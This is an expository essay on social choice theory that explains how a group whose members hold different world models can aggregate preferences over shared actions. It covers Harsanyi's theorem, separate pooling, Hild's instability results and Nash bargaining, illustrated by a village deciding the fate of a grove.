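# Bargaining and voting over shared actions instead of over world states

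## Why people with different world models may share actions but not outcomes

Social choice theory is the study of how a group can turn its members' preferences into one decision. It usually begins with a list of possible outcomes, which every member ranks. But people who have to decide together may have different world models, meaning different accounts of what exists, what causes what and how likely each thing is. One member's account of what a decision would bring about may include souls, ancestors or the health of an ecosystem, while a neighbour's account leaves them out. When world models differ enough, no list of outcomes means the same thing to everyone.

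A group can avoid this difficulty by agreeing only on a list of actions it can carry out, under names that every member recognises. Each member scores each action using their own world model, and a bargaining or voting rule turns the scores into a decision.

### Expected utility and hidden variables

The scores come from expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under uncertainty. A person attaches a number, its utility, to each thing that might result from an action, multiplies that number by the probability of the result, and adds up the products. For an action with possible results x₁, …, xₖ and probabilities p₁, …, pₖ, the expected utility is

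p₁U(x₁) + … + pₖU(xₖ).

*Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* (Mongin and Pivato, 2018) describes two classic foundations for the formula. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, as in roulette, and proved that anyone whose preferences among gambles satisfy certain axioms ranks the gambles by such a sum. Leonard Savage considered cases where the probabilities are not given, as in a horse race. He derived both a utility function and subjective probabilities from a person's preferences, and these probabilities typically differ between people.

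*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) uses fruit to explain where utilities come from. If someone likes bananas best and coconuts least, bananas can be assigned a utility of 1 and coconuts 0. The utility of a strawberry is the probability s at which this person is indifferent between a strawberry for certain and a gamble that yields a banana with probability s and a coconut otherwise. Other fruits would serve equally well as endpoints, and using them would stretch and shift the scale without changing any of the person's preferences. One person's 80 therefore has no fixed relation to another person's 80 until somebody decides how to line up the two scales.

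The formula lets utility depend on things a person cannot see. In *The Pointers Problem*, the AI researcher John Wentworth models a human being as a maximiser of expected utility and argues that such a person cares mostly about hidden variables, which the world model posits but nobody observes directly. These include trees and other people's happiness, which a person infers from light and sound. Somebody who values the happiness of ghosts wants the ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are, but if there are no ghosts, the wish refers to nothing. The pointers problem is to find out what the hidden variables in one person's world model correspond to in the world or in somebody else's model. Wentworth poses it for AI systems meant to serve human values. He expects mixed results, because the concept of a tree fits a pattern that even an alien could recognise, while the concept of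 a ghost probably fits nothing. A person faces the same problem when trying to judge an outcome by a neighbour's values.

### Harsanyi's theorem and its list of outcomes

The best-known argument for adding people's utilities together goes back to the economist John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. He joined expected utility theory to the Pareto principle, by which a group should prefer one option to another if everyone in it does. In Mongin and Pivato's statement the theorem has three premises. Each individual's preferences among lotteries over social outcomes satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. The group's preferences satisfy them too. And the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every individual is, and prefers a lottery that at least one individual prefers and nobody ranks lower. It follows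 that there are positive weights w₁, …, wₙ and a constant b such that, for every lottery p,

W(p) = w₁U₁(p) + … + wₙUₙ(p) + b,

where Uᵢ is individual i's expected utility and W is the group's. The weights themselves remain open. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, pin them down with further axioms, under which each person's worst alternative counts as 0 and the best as 1. The additive form is also fairly sturdy: according to *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025), a group that violates the Pareto principle only slightly still ends up close to a weighted sum.

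An example from Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, in which Ann and Bob divide some fruit, shows why the group's value for an outcome is a weighted sum of its members' values. Both value bananas at 1 and coconuts at 0. Suppose that Ann values an apple at 0.6 and Bob values a strawberry at 0.8. They compare two bets on a fair coin. In the first, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives them both coconuts. In the second, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. In either bet, Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. Both are indifferent between the bets, so the group must be too. This requires the value of pleasing both to equal the value of pleasing Ann alone plus the value of pleasing Bob alone. If the group values "banana for Ann, coconut for Bob" at 0.5, and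 the reverse also at 0.5, then it values the apple for Ann with the strawberry for Bob at 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.7.

The lottery p has no subscript in the formula, so Ann and Bob evaluate the same lottery. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2001) object in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* that this assumes agreement on all probabilities. It also assumes agreement on the outcomes that have those probabilities. Mongin and Pivato similarly remark that Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem for voting is most naturally read as assuming that the people ranking the alternatives are certain of how the alternatives are described and agree on that description.

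Economists have done much to relax the assumption that people share the same probabilities. Gilboa and colleagues use Savage's framework but give each person i a private probability measure μᵢ and a private utility function uᵢ. Harsanyi's conclusion then breaks down in general. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) reaches the related result that, under two Pareto conditions, society can respect everyone's preferences only if all share a single probability distribution. But in Savage's framework everyone still shares the set S of states and the set X of outcomes, and an action is a function from S to X. A believer in ancestral spirits and a sceptic can therefore assign different probabilities to the states, but they must use the same sets of states and outcomes.

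The group could try writing a longer list of outcomes, with an entry for every combination of everybody's variables. Harsanyi's own proof needs something similar. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that it rests on an assumption he left unstated until 1992, roughly that any outcome for one person can go together with any outcome for another. Mathematicians can do without this assumption, but the algebra is then harder and the weights are no longer unique. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk think the assumption is innocuous because ethics may consider situations that are merely logically possible. Their defence works for a sceptic who grants that there might have been spirits, but it works less well for somebody whose world model has no concept of spirits and who therefore has no probability or utility to enter.

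Keeping only the outcomes that everyone understands does not help much either. *Do You Know What I Mean?* (2025) represents people's views of the world as languages, and their common awareness as the intersection of those languages. The intersection may well contain "there is a fence round the trees", but it need not contain anything that a member cares about for its own sake. Mongin and Pivato credit Hild, Jeffrey and Risse with a further objection to outcome lists, which is that a final consequence in one description is an uncertain prospect in a more thorough one. A carpenter can treat the fence round the trees as a final consequence, but a believer in spirits is still uncertain what it will lead to.

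### Three steps that share only actions

An action-level scheme, which economists would call ex ante aggregation because it uses people's evaluations from before the uncertainty resolves, goes as follows.

1. The group draws up a common list of actions. One of them is the default, meaning what happens if the members reach no agreement.
2. Each person i gives each action a a score vᵢ(a), the expectation of uᵢ given a under person i's own model: vᵢ(a) = Σₕ Pᵢ(h | a) · uᵢ(h). The sum runs over the situations h that person i's world model allows.
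3. A rule maps all the scores to one action or to a lottery among actions. Nash bargaining, a vote and a moral parliament of delegates are all candidates.

In the second step, the probabilities, the utilities and the range of situations are all specific to person i, and only the action a is shared. Critch and Russell (2017) set up the problem of a machine with several owners this way in *Servant of Many Masters*. Each owner has a private set of states, private beliefs about how the states change and a private utility function over them. The owners' models need to match only in the available actions, the possible observations and the number of time steps. Harsanyi's formula is the special case in which the owners share all their beliefs.

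Harsanyi's theorem also applies when actions take the place of outcomes and the lotteries are draws among actions, with odds that everyone accepts. A person's score for an even draw between two actions is then the average of that person's scores for the two actions, so every individual satisfies the theorem's premise. If the group's preferences among such draws satisfy the axioms and the Pareto principle, the group must rank actions by a weighted sum of the scores vᵢ(a), however much its members disagree about the world. This gives the group a ranking of actions, but no beliefs of its own and no view on which outcomes are better.

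The scores can be no better than the world models used to produce them. Wentworth considers having people rank actions directly and concludes that this might work for ideal reasoners who have accurate world models, unlimited computing power, and exact knowledge of where each action fits into their models. Actual people meet none of these conditions. His example is a premodern thinker whose world model might have had no place for genetic engineering. In that case, the probabilities Pᵢ(h | a) for that action do not exist.

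### The village and the grove

In an invented numerical example of the scheme, a village must decide what to do with a grove. It can fence off the trees and keep everyone out (Fence), fell some of them (Thin), fell all of them (Clear), or carry on as before (Leave), which is the default. Ada values the presence of the ancestors in the grove, Ben values its species, and Cora values the village's income. They score each action from 0 to 100.

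| | Values | Fence | Thin | Clear | Leave (default) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | the ancestors' presence | 100 | 50 | 0 | 40 |
| Ben | the grove's species | 60 | 100 | 0 | 30 |
| Cora | village income | 10 | 70 | 100 | 20 |

Ada's utility is 100 if the ancestors stay and 0 if they depart, so her score for an action is 100 times her probability that they stay, given that action. She is certain that they will stay if there is a fence and leave if the trees are removed, so those actions score 100 and 0. She gives them an even chance of staying if the trees are thinned, which scores 50, and a 0.4 chance if the village carries on as before, with goats and firewood gatherers coming and going, which scores 40. Ben's and Cora's scores come from the same kind of sum over their own variables. No one could tell from Ada's 50 alone that it is about ancestors. A villager who was sure the ancestors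 would stay but only half cared could also have reported 50.

Cora's lowest score is 10 because she sets zero at no income at all, and even a fenced grove would earn the village a little. This scale is a choice. Peitler and Schlag have one rule that scales each person's utilities over everything possible in the setting, and another that scales them over the feasible menu alone. On the menu-based scale, Cora's scores would be 0, 67, 100 and 11.

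### Separate pooling

The main alternative is separate pooling, or ex post aggregation, in which the group merges its members' probabilities into one set of beliefs and their utilities into one utility function, then evaluates the actions as a single person would. Gilboa and colleagues defend a version that uses a weighted combination of the individual probabilities and a weighted combination of the individual utilities. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) derives from axioms a more specific rule that averages the beliefs, rescales everyone's utilities to the same range, and sums the rescaled utilities.

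In the grove example, suppose that Ben and Cora assign zero probability to the ancestors' presence whatever the village does, and that all three people agree about species and income. If the action-level rule adds their scores, Fence gets 170, Thin 220, Clear 100 and Leave 90. Under separate pooling with equal weights, the probability that the ancestors stay falls to a third of Ada's figure for every action. Her contribution to each total also falls to a third, from 100 to about 33 for Fence. The totals become roughly 103 for Fence, 187 for Thin, 100 for Clear and 63 for Leave. Thin wins under both rules, but Fence's lead over Clear shrinks from 70 points to about 3. If Ada's weight in the averaged belief were below 0.3, Clear would overtake Fence.

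Advocates of separate pooling can call this a correction. Gilboa and colleagues hold that probabilities, unlike tastes, can be right or wrong, and Mongin and Pivato report the related complaint that ex ante aggregation gives individuals authority over facts as well as values. If there are no ancestors in the grove, a village that gives full weight to Ada's 100 may give up timber money to protect nothing. The argument is strong where evidence could settle the dispute, such as whether thinning harms the birds. It is weaker for the ancestors, because Ada and her neighbours may not accept any observation as a test, and because the pooled probability that the ancestors stay behind a fence, one third, is a belief that none of the three villagers holds. Separate pooling also needs a probability from everyone. If Cora replies that she does not know what it would mean for an ancestor to stay, instead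 of writing zero, there is no full set of probabilities to average, whereas the twelve scores in the table are complete without her answer.

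## What must still be shared: action names, observations and chance devices

The members can fill in the twelve scores in the village's table without agreeing about ancestors, but they must agree on which action each column heading names. If Ada and Ben have different actions in mind when they score Thin, the sum of their scores is not a score for any one action. What else the members must share depends on how the group uses the scores.

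| What the group does | What members must share | What can differ between members |
|---|---|---|
| Picks one action | The names of the actions, including the default | States, causes, probabilities, utilities |
| Draws lots among actions | Also an event on whose odds everyone agrees | States, causes, all other probabilities, utilities |
| Adopts a policy | Also the observations that the policy refers to, and the number of time steps | Also how likely each observation is and what it indicates |

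### Actions as labels

Schipper (2009), in *Awareness-Dependent Subjective Expected Utility*, treats an act as a label whose meaning depends on what the decision maker can conceive of. Schipper replaces Savage's single set of states with a family of state spaces, some with a richer vocabulary than others, and defines each act on all of them. "Buy the firm" is one such act. One investor may be aware of a possible lawsuit but not of a possible invention, while another is aware of the invention but not the lawsuit. Each interprets the label in a space that includes the possibility they are aware of and lacks the other, so they can value the purchase very differently even though both would sign the same contract.

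Schipper shows how choices can reveal the difference between being unaware of something and giving it probability zero. Under contract 1 the buyer of a firm pays for any lawsuit, and under contract 2 the seller pays. Under contract 3 the seller also pays, but the buyer owes the seller compensation if no lawsuit comes. A buyer who is certain that there will be no lawsuit is indifferent between contracts 1 and 2 but likes contract 3 less, because she expects to owe the compensation. A buyer who has missed these clauses and never thought of a lawsuit is indifferent among all three. Cora's choices would differ in the same way depending on whether she did not know what an ancestor's staying meant or gave it probability zero.

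Schipper's model describes one person at different levels of awareness, with the same set of prizes, and lotteries over them, at every level. A group without common outcomes can borrow only the model's idea of labelling actions.

### Observations and time steps

For several people, Critch and Russell give an exact definition. They describe each person j's view of the problem as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that acts repeatedly without seeing the full state of its surroundings:

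Dʲ = (Sʲ, A, Tʲ, Uʲ, O, Ωʲ, n).

Sʲ is the set of states that person j thinks possible. Tʲ contains j's probabilities for how actions change the state, and Ωʲ contains j's probabilities for what one would observe in each state. Uʲ is j's utility for whole sequences of states. The actions A, the observations O and the number of time steps n have no superscript because they are the same for everyone. Critch and Russell call two such problems compatible if any policy for one can also serve as a policy for the other.

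The village might adopt the policy "fence the grove for a year, then thin it if there are more than forty nests", since everyone can count nests. People can also share an observation while disagreeing entirely about what it indicates, because Ωʲ is private. Suppose the village will thin the grove unless a diviner's rods fall crossed. Ada thinks the rods fall crossed exactly when the ancestors object, while Cora thinks they fall crossed one time in four for no reason. Both can score the policy and will know which action it requires once the rods have fallen. They could not share the policy "thin the grove unless the ancestors object", because Cora would never know which action it required.

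Critch and Russell also assume that the people know one another's beliefs at the outset and, knowing them, do not want to revise their own any further. They call this assumption critical. A person can work out a score without it, but the score may later change. Ben's 100 for Thin could fall once Cora explains why she expects the woodcutters to take more than they agreed to.

### A chance device that everyone accepts

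All the members must agree on the odds of the event that decides a lottery, so that everyone averages the actions' scores in the same proportions. Critch and Russell assume in their model that everyone evaluates a random choice among policies using the same odds.

If people disagree about the odds of a random draw, using it amounts to a bet. Suppose the village will fence the grove if it rains on the feast day and clear it if it doesn't. Ada gives rain a probability of 0.8, so her expected score is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80. Cora gives it a probability of 0.3, so hers is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 100 = 73. A fair coin would give Ada 50 and Cora 55. Both prefer the arrangement based on rain, but only because each expects it to lead to the action she wants. The village could still adopt it as a policy that responds to an observation, but no single pair of odds on Fence and Clear produces both scores.

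Members must agree on the odds of the chance event, and the event must also have no connection with anything a member cares about. Ada may accept that a lot is equally likely to fall on Fence or on Thin, but believe that the ancestors steer it so that it falls on Thin only when they would tolerate thinning. She would then expect the ancestors to stay whatever the result, so the draw would score 100 for her instead of the average, 75.

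People with very different beliefs can often find a suitable event. *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (Pivato and Tchouante, 2024) builds on Henri Poincaré's explanation of why people assign the same odds to a roulette wheel without understanding exactly how it produces its results. The paper's example uses the later decimal digits of an uncertain number. Suppose Ada and Cora disagree about what fraction x of the barn the harvest will fill. Ada expects a good year, with probability density 2x, while Cora expects a bad one, with density 2(1 − x). The village will fence the grove if a chosen digit of x is from 0 to 4.

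| Digit used | Ada's probability of Fence | Cora's probability of Fence |
|---|---|---|
| First decimal | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Second decimal | 0.475 | 0.525 |
| Third decimal | 0.4975 | 0.5025 |

Later digits divide the scale into ever narrower strips that alternate between Fence and Clear. A smooth density hardly changes from one strip to the next, so the two actions get almost equal probability. In Pivato and Tchouante's example, this works for everyone whose beliefs have a continuous density, but not for somebody who is certain that the ancestors will fill the barn to exactly three quarters.

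### When one person's pruning is another's desecration

The name of an action can presuppose one side's view of it. Suppose Ben proposes to prune the old trees, and Ada calls this desecration. The village can replace both words with a description of what people would physically do: on the first Monday in March, four villagers cut the dead branches from the thirty oldest trees with hand saws and carry them out by the north path. Both can tell whether this has happened, so Ada can score it as desecration and Ben as pruning without agreeing on what to call it.

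*Savage's Theorem under changing awareness* (Dietrich 2016) offers a way to model this. Dietrich starts with an objective act, which assigns an outcome to every state, with both described as an all-knowing observer would describe them. He then groups the states and outcomes into the coarser categories an agent has in mind in a particular context. The same objective act can be a gamble under one grouping and a sure thing under another. Dietrich considers a single agent, but two villagers can differ in the same way. The cutting may be a sure thing for Ben, who thinks only about the health of the trees, and a gamble for Ada.

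Agents cannot always represent an act. Dietrich gives the example of an act that makes the agent rich if a coin lands heads and poor if it lands tails. If the agent distinguishes being rich from being poor, but their states leave out the coin, they would have to assign two outcomes to a single state. A villager in that position cannot report a score for the act until their world model has more states.

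A physical description of an action is enough if everyone can tell from it whether the group has carried out the action, and if it includes every detail that affects anyone's score. First drafts often leave out such a detail. Ada might score the cutting at 70 if an elder first asks the ancestors' permission, and at 10 if nobody does. If the description doesn't mention permission and she thinks the chances are even, she has to report 40. The village can list the two versions as separate actions, and Ben and Cora can give both the same score without understanding why Ada distinguishes them. But adding near-duplicates to the list can change the result of some votes.

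The approach fails when part of the action is not physical. If Ada thinks that cutting desecrates the grove only when the cutters feel contempt, it doesn't help the village to list "prune with respect", because nobody could check whether the group had done it. Ada can still score the cutting itself by estimating how likely contempt is. "Sell the grove" raises a different problem, because a sale exists only under rules of ownership. If Ada denies that anyone can own the grove, she can still score "sign this paper and let the buyer's woodcutters in" by what she thinks would follow, but she cannot use the score to object that the village has no right to put the action on the list.

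### What happens when a world model grows more detailed

World models also become more detailed over time. Hild studies how this should affect a group's decision, starting with Hild (2001), in *The Instability of Robust Aggregation*. One model refines another if it meets three conditions:

- It can describe everything that the old model described, and it draws distinctions that the old model did not.
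- It gives the old events their old probabilities.
- It gives the old actions their old scores.

In Hild's example, company directors first consider only whether to build a factory in Europe. They then distinguish owning a factory while the euro rises from owning one while it does not. This finer model also contains new actions, such as insuring against a rise.

The old scores can stay the same because a utility in a coarse model is already an average over possibilities that the model does not separate. Ada assigns a utility of 100 to the ancestors staying. She could refine this by assigning 120 to their staying in peace and 40 to their staying in grief. If she thinks that ancestors who stay have a 0.75 chance of being at peace, the average is still 0.75 × 120 + 0.25 × 40 = 100. None of her scores changes if that chance is the same under every action. If she instead realises that a fence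 would cause the ancestors grief, her score for Fence falls, but this is a change of mind and not a refinement in Hild's sense.

Hild calls a rule stable if refining everybody's models never changes the group's choice among the old actions. Action-level rules are stable whenever they satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives, which here means that the choice from a set of available actions depends only on people's scores for the actions in that set. This follows because a refinement does not change the old actions' scores, and any actions it adds do not affect a choice among the old ones. The converse also holds, provided that the rule still works when the list of actions is shortened. These results require the members to share only the set of actions.

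The independence condition is weaker than it may sound. Hild lists several rules that meet it, including weighted sums whose weights do not depend on which actions people can conceive of, and the Borda count, in which each voter gives an action one point for every available action they rank below it.

Rules that rescale people's scores need more care. Suppose the village can afford only Fence or Clear, and it scales each person's scores so that the worst action they can conceive of gets 0 and the best gets 100. With the four actions in the original table, Fence gets 100 + 60 + 0 = 160 and Clear gets 100. Then Ada thinks of rebuilding an ancient shrine, which the village cannot afford but which would score 400 on her old scale. If the others' scales stay the same, Ada's score for Fence falls to 25 and its total falls to 85, so Clear wins because of an action that nobody can choose. If the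 village instead sets the scales using only the two affordable actions, Fence wins 200 to 100 both before and after Ada thinks of the shrine. Dietrich similarly warns that when awareness changes, a rational agent may have to rescale the utilities even of outcomes that the change does not affect.

### Reversals under separate pooling

Pooling probabilities and utilities separately can reverse the group's choice even when nobody's scores change. In the following example, only Ada and Cora choose between Fence and Clear. The rule averages their probabilities with equal weights and adds their utilities, which are on fixed scales.

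At first Ada's and Cora's models contain no uncertainty, so the rule adds Ada's 100 and Cora's 10 for Fence, and Ada's 0 and Cora's 100 for Clear. They then add the question of whether the ancestors would stay behind a fence. Ada is certain they would, and Cora is certain they would not. Later they add the question of whether the timber buyer will pay. Cora is certain he will, and her 100 for Clear depends on it, but Ada is certain he will not.

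| Level of detail | Fence | Clear | Choice under separate pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 100 + 10 = 110 | 0 + 100 = 100 | Fence |
| Adds the ancestors | 50 + 10 = 60 | 0 + 100 = 100 | Clear |
| Adds the timber buyer | 50 + 10 = 60 | 0 + 50 = 50 | Fence |

At every level, Ada's own scores remain 100 and 0 and Cora's remain 10 and 100, so a rule that adds scores chooses Fence by 110 to 100.

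This example stops after two reversals, but *Stable Aggregation of Preferences* (Hild 2001) finds that nearly every rule for separate pooling is unstable, including every rule that satisfies the Pareto principle. If the rule also satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, the reversals never end in some cases. *Flipping and ex post aggregation* (Hild, Jeffrey and Risse 2003) calls the effect flipping.

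The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a "robust" method that combines features of both approaches. It applies an action-level rule to the real members and to hypothetical members who combine one person's beliefs with another's utilities, so three villagers become nine evaluators. Levi was responding to a theorem that if a two-member group maximises expected utility and obeys the Pareto principle, its members must have either the same probabilities or, apart from the choice of scale, the same utilities. If the robust method adds up all the evaluations, it ranks actions exactly as separate pooling with equal weights does, so the reversals in the table affect it too.

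Hild proves that robust rules can also reverse endlessly, and the construction in one of the proofs carries over to the grove. Suppose the village will build a fence of either stone or timber, at the same cost. Ada is certain that the ancestors will stay behind either fence, and if they stay, nothing else matters to her. Cora is certain that there are no ancestors and cares only about income. Both are indifferent, and so is the hypothetical member with Ada's beliefs and Cora's utilities. The hypothetical member with Cora's beliefs and Ada's utilities prefers stone, because Ada would want a stone fence as a memorial if the grove were empty. A robust rule that satisfies the Pareto principle must therefore choose stone.

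Then Ada considers that the stone would come from an old burial field, and she would prefer timber to such stone if the grove were empty. Her real scores do not change, because she gives an empty grove no probability, but the group switches to timber. A further detail about the timber could switch the group back, and this could continue without end, although no actual villager has ever preferred one fence to the other.

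The general results also assume that the rule can handle any combination of beliefs and utilities and that it ignores changes that only affect names. Under these assumptions, a rule is unstable if it sometimes chooses differently for two groups whose real scores are identical. The proof of endless reversals that uses the Pareto principle also requires that people can be certain of something, as does the story of the two fences. These results do not depend on expected utility, and Hild extends them to several rival theories of choice.

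A supporter of separate pooling could welcome the village's switch from Fence to Clear, because it reflects a disagreement about facts that was hidden in the coarse model. This is a good defence if the group has a reason to stop at some level of detail. Hild argues that it has none, since there may be no final description of the world, people could not recognise one if they reached it, and it would be too complex to use. Whoever picks the level of detail could also steer the decision.

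In correspondence with Hild, Levi suggested that choosing the level might itself be an ethical and political judgement. Hild answers that the members would then disagree about that too. It is hard to see what description villagers could share if they have no hidden variables in common. Action-level rules avoid the problem by ignoring the reasons behind a score, so the village would choose Fence by the same ten points however weak Ada's reasons for her 100 were.

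### Building a common state space from people's choices

Another response is to construct the missing common states. Kiguchi, Hayashi and Takeoka (2025), in *Collective State Spaces*, do this using people's preferences among menus, which are sets of options to choose from later. Somebody who buys both ice cream and apple pie for tomorrow's lunch, intending to eat only one, evidently has more than one possible state in mind, perhaps sunshine and rain. Person i's value for a menu X is

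Uᵢ(X) = Σₛ πᵢ(s) · maxₓ uᵢ(x, s),

where πᵢ(s) is the probability of state s and the maximum is over the options x in X. The motivating case is a company whose head of cars thinks about petrol and hydrogen engines, while its head of AI thinks about Google and Apple. The chief executive has to combine the two.

One tempting principle is that if no member would ever need an extra option, the group does not need it either. But the principle leads to a group that, in each of its states, adopts the tastes of a single member. It also excludes compromises, because an option that is everybody's close second choice is never anybody's favourite. Kiguchi and colleagues replace it with four axioms:

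- The group does not need an option that one member would never need and that every other member always finds no better than anything already on the menu.
- If members' tastes are sure to conflict in certain ways, the group gains from adding some compromise.
- If everyone would rather fix on one option now than fix on another, so would the group.
- If everyone already knows that each of two options will be as good as a common best option or as bad as a common worst one, the group needs only one of the two.

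These axioms hold exactly when the group's states are all the combinations of one state from each member, the group's utility in each combination is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, and the group's probabilities for each member's states match that member's own probabilities.

In the village, Ada might distinguish angry from contented ancestors, and Cora might distinguish high from low timber prices. Combining these distinctions would give the group four states, and neither woman would need an opinion about the other's distinction. But the group would need a probability that the ancestors are angry and timber prices are high, which neither woman has supplied.

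Suppose Ada scores Fence at 100 and Clear at 0 when the ancestors are angry, and Cora does the opposite when prices are high. Otherwise, each gives both actions 50. If anger and high prices each have probability one half, and the group adds the two scores with equal weights, either action alone is worth 100 to the group. Keeping both options open is worth 125 if anger and prices are independent, nearly 150 if anger almost always comes with low prices, and barely more than 100 if it almost always comes with high prices. The axioms allow all three cases.

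Besides a list of actions, the construction requires the members to share a finite set of outcomes and to agree on the odds of every lottery over them. There must also be two lotteries that they all rank in the same order in every state. "The grove has a fence" could count as an outcome, since Ada's states can include everything she believes about the fence.

If the group has to pick one action now, the common states make no difference. A menu with a single option leaves nothing to choose later, and because the group's probabilities match each member's own, the group values that menu at the weighted sum of the members' scores.

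## Nash bargaining over actions

So far the village has compared actions by adding up its members' scores, so the result depends on the scale each person uses. If Cora multiplied all her scores by ten, Clear would beat Thin by 1,000 points to 850, even though her opinion of each action hadn't changed. The mathematician John Nash proposed a bargaining rule that gives the same result whatever scales people use, but it requires the group to specify what happens if it fails to agree.

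### The bargaining problem and Nash's rule

In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) considered two people who had more than one way to cooperate for mutual benefit. He assumed that they were highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences, and asked what each should expect to get.

A bargaining problem consists of a set S of score combinations that the group can bring about and the combination d that the default gives. In the village, each action gives one combination. Thin, for example, gives 50 for Ada, 100 for Ben and 70 for Cora. Lotteries give the combinations in between, so an even draw between Fence and Thin gives 75, 80 and 40. This makes S convex, meaning it contains the line segment between any two of its points. The default, Leave, gives d = (40, 30, 20).

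Nash's rule first sets aside every option that leaves somebody worse off than the default. Among the rest, it picks the option a with the largest product of gains:

(v₁(a) − d₁) × (v₂(a) − d₂) × … × (vₙ(a) − dₙ).

In Nash's own example, Bill and Jack have nine possessions between them and no money. Under the rule, Bill trades a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife. Bill gains 12 on his scale and Jack gains 5 on his, so the product is 60. If Jack also gave up his hat, the gains would be 14 and 3, and the product would be 42. Bill's 12 can't be compared with Jack's 5, because each man's unit is arbitrary.

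### The grove with Leave as the default

Subtracting everyone's score for Leave gives the following gains.

| | Ada | Ben | Cora | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fence | 60 | 30 | −10 | Excluded, as Cora loses |
| Thin | 10 | 70 | 50 | 35,000 |
| Clear | −40 | −30 | 80 | Excluded, as Ada and Ben lose |
| Fence with probability 0.23, otherwise Thin | 21.6 | 60.8 | 36.1 | About 47,300 |

If the village has to pick a single action, Thin wins because it is the only one that everybody prefers over Leave. Actions that make anyone worse off than Leave have to be excluded because two losses multiply to a positive number, which would give Clear a product of 96,000.

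With lotteries, the village can do better by the rule's standard. If it fences with probability p and thins otherwise, the product is

(10 + 50p)(70 − 40p)(50 − 60p),

which is largest at p ≈ 0.231. Compared with Thin for certain, this more than doubles Ada's gain, while Ben's gain falls by 13% and Cora's by 28%. A product responds to proportional changes, so a few extra points count for a lot when they go to the person who has gained least. Clear gets no probability at all, because even a small chance of it would lower the product.

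If Cora multiplies her scores by ten, her gains become −100, 500 and 800. Every product in the comparison becomes ten times as large, so the largest is still the one at p ≈ 0.231. If she instead adds 1,000 to all her scores, her gains stay the same, because the 1,000 cancels when she subtracts her score for Leave. So nobody has to decide how many points of Cora's income equal one point of Ada's ancestral presence.

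Cora accepts the lottery because her expected score is 56, compared with 20 from Leave. But if the lottery picks Fence, she scores 10 and would rather have had no agreement. The village can use the lottery only if it can hold her to the result. If it can't, Thin is the only action that leaves nobody preferring the default afterwards.

### The four axioms and the proof

Nash derived the product from conditions that a fair or rational bargain should meet. His proof covers two people. Roth (1979), in *An Impossibility Result Concerning n-Person Bargaining Games*, states the theorem for any number, with these four axioms:

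- Pareto optimality: no other available option gives somebody more and nobody less.
- Symmetry: if the problem looks the same from everyone's position, everyone gets the same.
- Scale independence: if someone multiplies their scores by a positive number or adds a constant to them, the group still chooses the same option.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some options disappear, but the chosen option and the default remain, the group still chooses the same option.

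Nash's condition relates the choice from a larger set to the choice from a smaller one. Hild's condition has the same name but limits which scores can affect a choice. If the default is one of the available actions, Nash's rule also satisfies Hild's condition, so refining the villagers' world models cannot change the result.

The grove shows how the proof works. Because of scale independence, we can first divide each person's gains by their gain from the lottery with the largest product of gains. That lottery then gives everyone a gain of exactly 1.

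| | Ada | Ben | Cora | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fence | 2.783 | 0.494 | −0.277 | 3.000 |
| Thin | 0.464 | 1.152 | 1.384 | 3.000 |
| Clear | −1.855 | −0.494 | 2.214 | −0.135 |
| Leave | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The lottery | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

No option can have a total above 3. If one did, the village could raise the product above 1 by mixing a small chance of that option into the lottery, but the lottery already has the largest possible product. This argument requires convexity, which ensures that the mixture is available.

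The next step uses an imaginary, larger problem that contains all the real options and is symmetric among the three villagers, but still has no option with a total gain above 3. By symmetry, its solution gives everyone the same gain. By Pareto optimality, that gain is 1, the most that all three can have at once. This solution, (1, 1, 1), is also available in the real problem. By independence of irrelevant alternatives, removing the imaginary options doesn't change the solution, so the village chooses the lottery.

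### Unequal weights

Symmetry is the axiom to drop if some people should count for more. According to *An Asymmetric Kalai-Smorodinsky Solution*, Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten characterised a weighted version of Nash's rule in 1972. It raises each person's gain to the power of that person's weight wᵢ before multiplying:

(v₁(a) − d₁)^w₁ × … × (vₙ(a) − dₙ)^wₙ.

The weights determine how much combined influence people with the same preferences have. Suppose Ada's sister joins the village and has the same scores as Ada. If everyone has a weight of 1, Ada's gain now appears twice in the product, and the probability of Fence rises from 0.23 to 0.42. If the village thinks each household should count once, it can give the sisters a weight of one half each, and the probability goes back to 0.23.

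*A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) applies the weighted rule to a single person who is unsure which moral theory is right. The theories take the place of the bargainers, each weighted by the person's credence in it. The paper mainly compares this rule with one that adds up the theories' values for an action, each multiplied by the person's credence in that theory. Much of what the paper finds about theories also holds for villagers.

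### Two options, and a third that both people like

With two people and two actions, a short formula gives the result. Suppose only Ada and Cora decide, the choice is between Fence and Clear, and q is the probability of Fence. With Leave as the default, Ada accepts any q above 0.4, since a smaller chance of Fence would leave her below 40. Cora accepts any q below about 0.89. If Ada's share of the weight is w, the rule picks

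q = 0.4 + w × (0.89 − 0.4).

With equal weights, this is the midpoint, about 0.64. If the formula gives a number above 1 or below 0 in another problem, the rule picks the nearer action with certainty.

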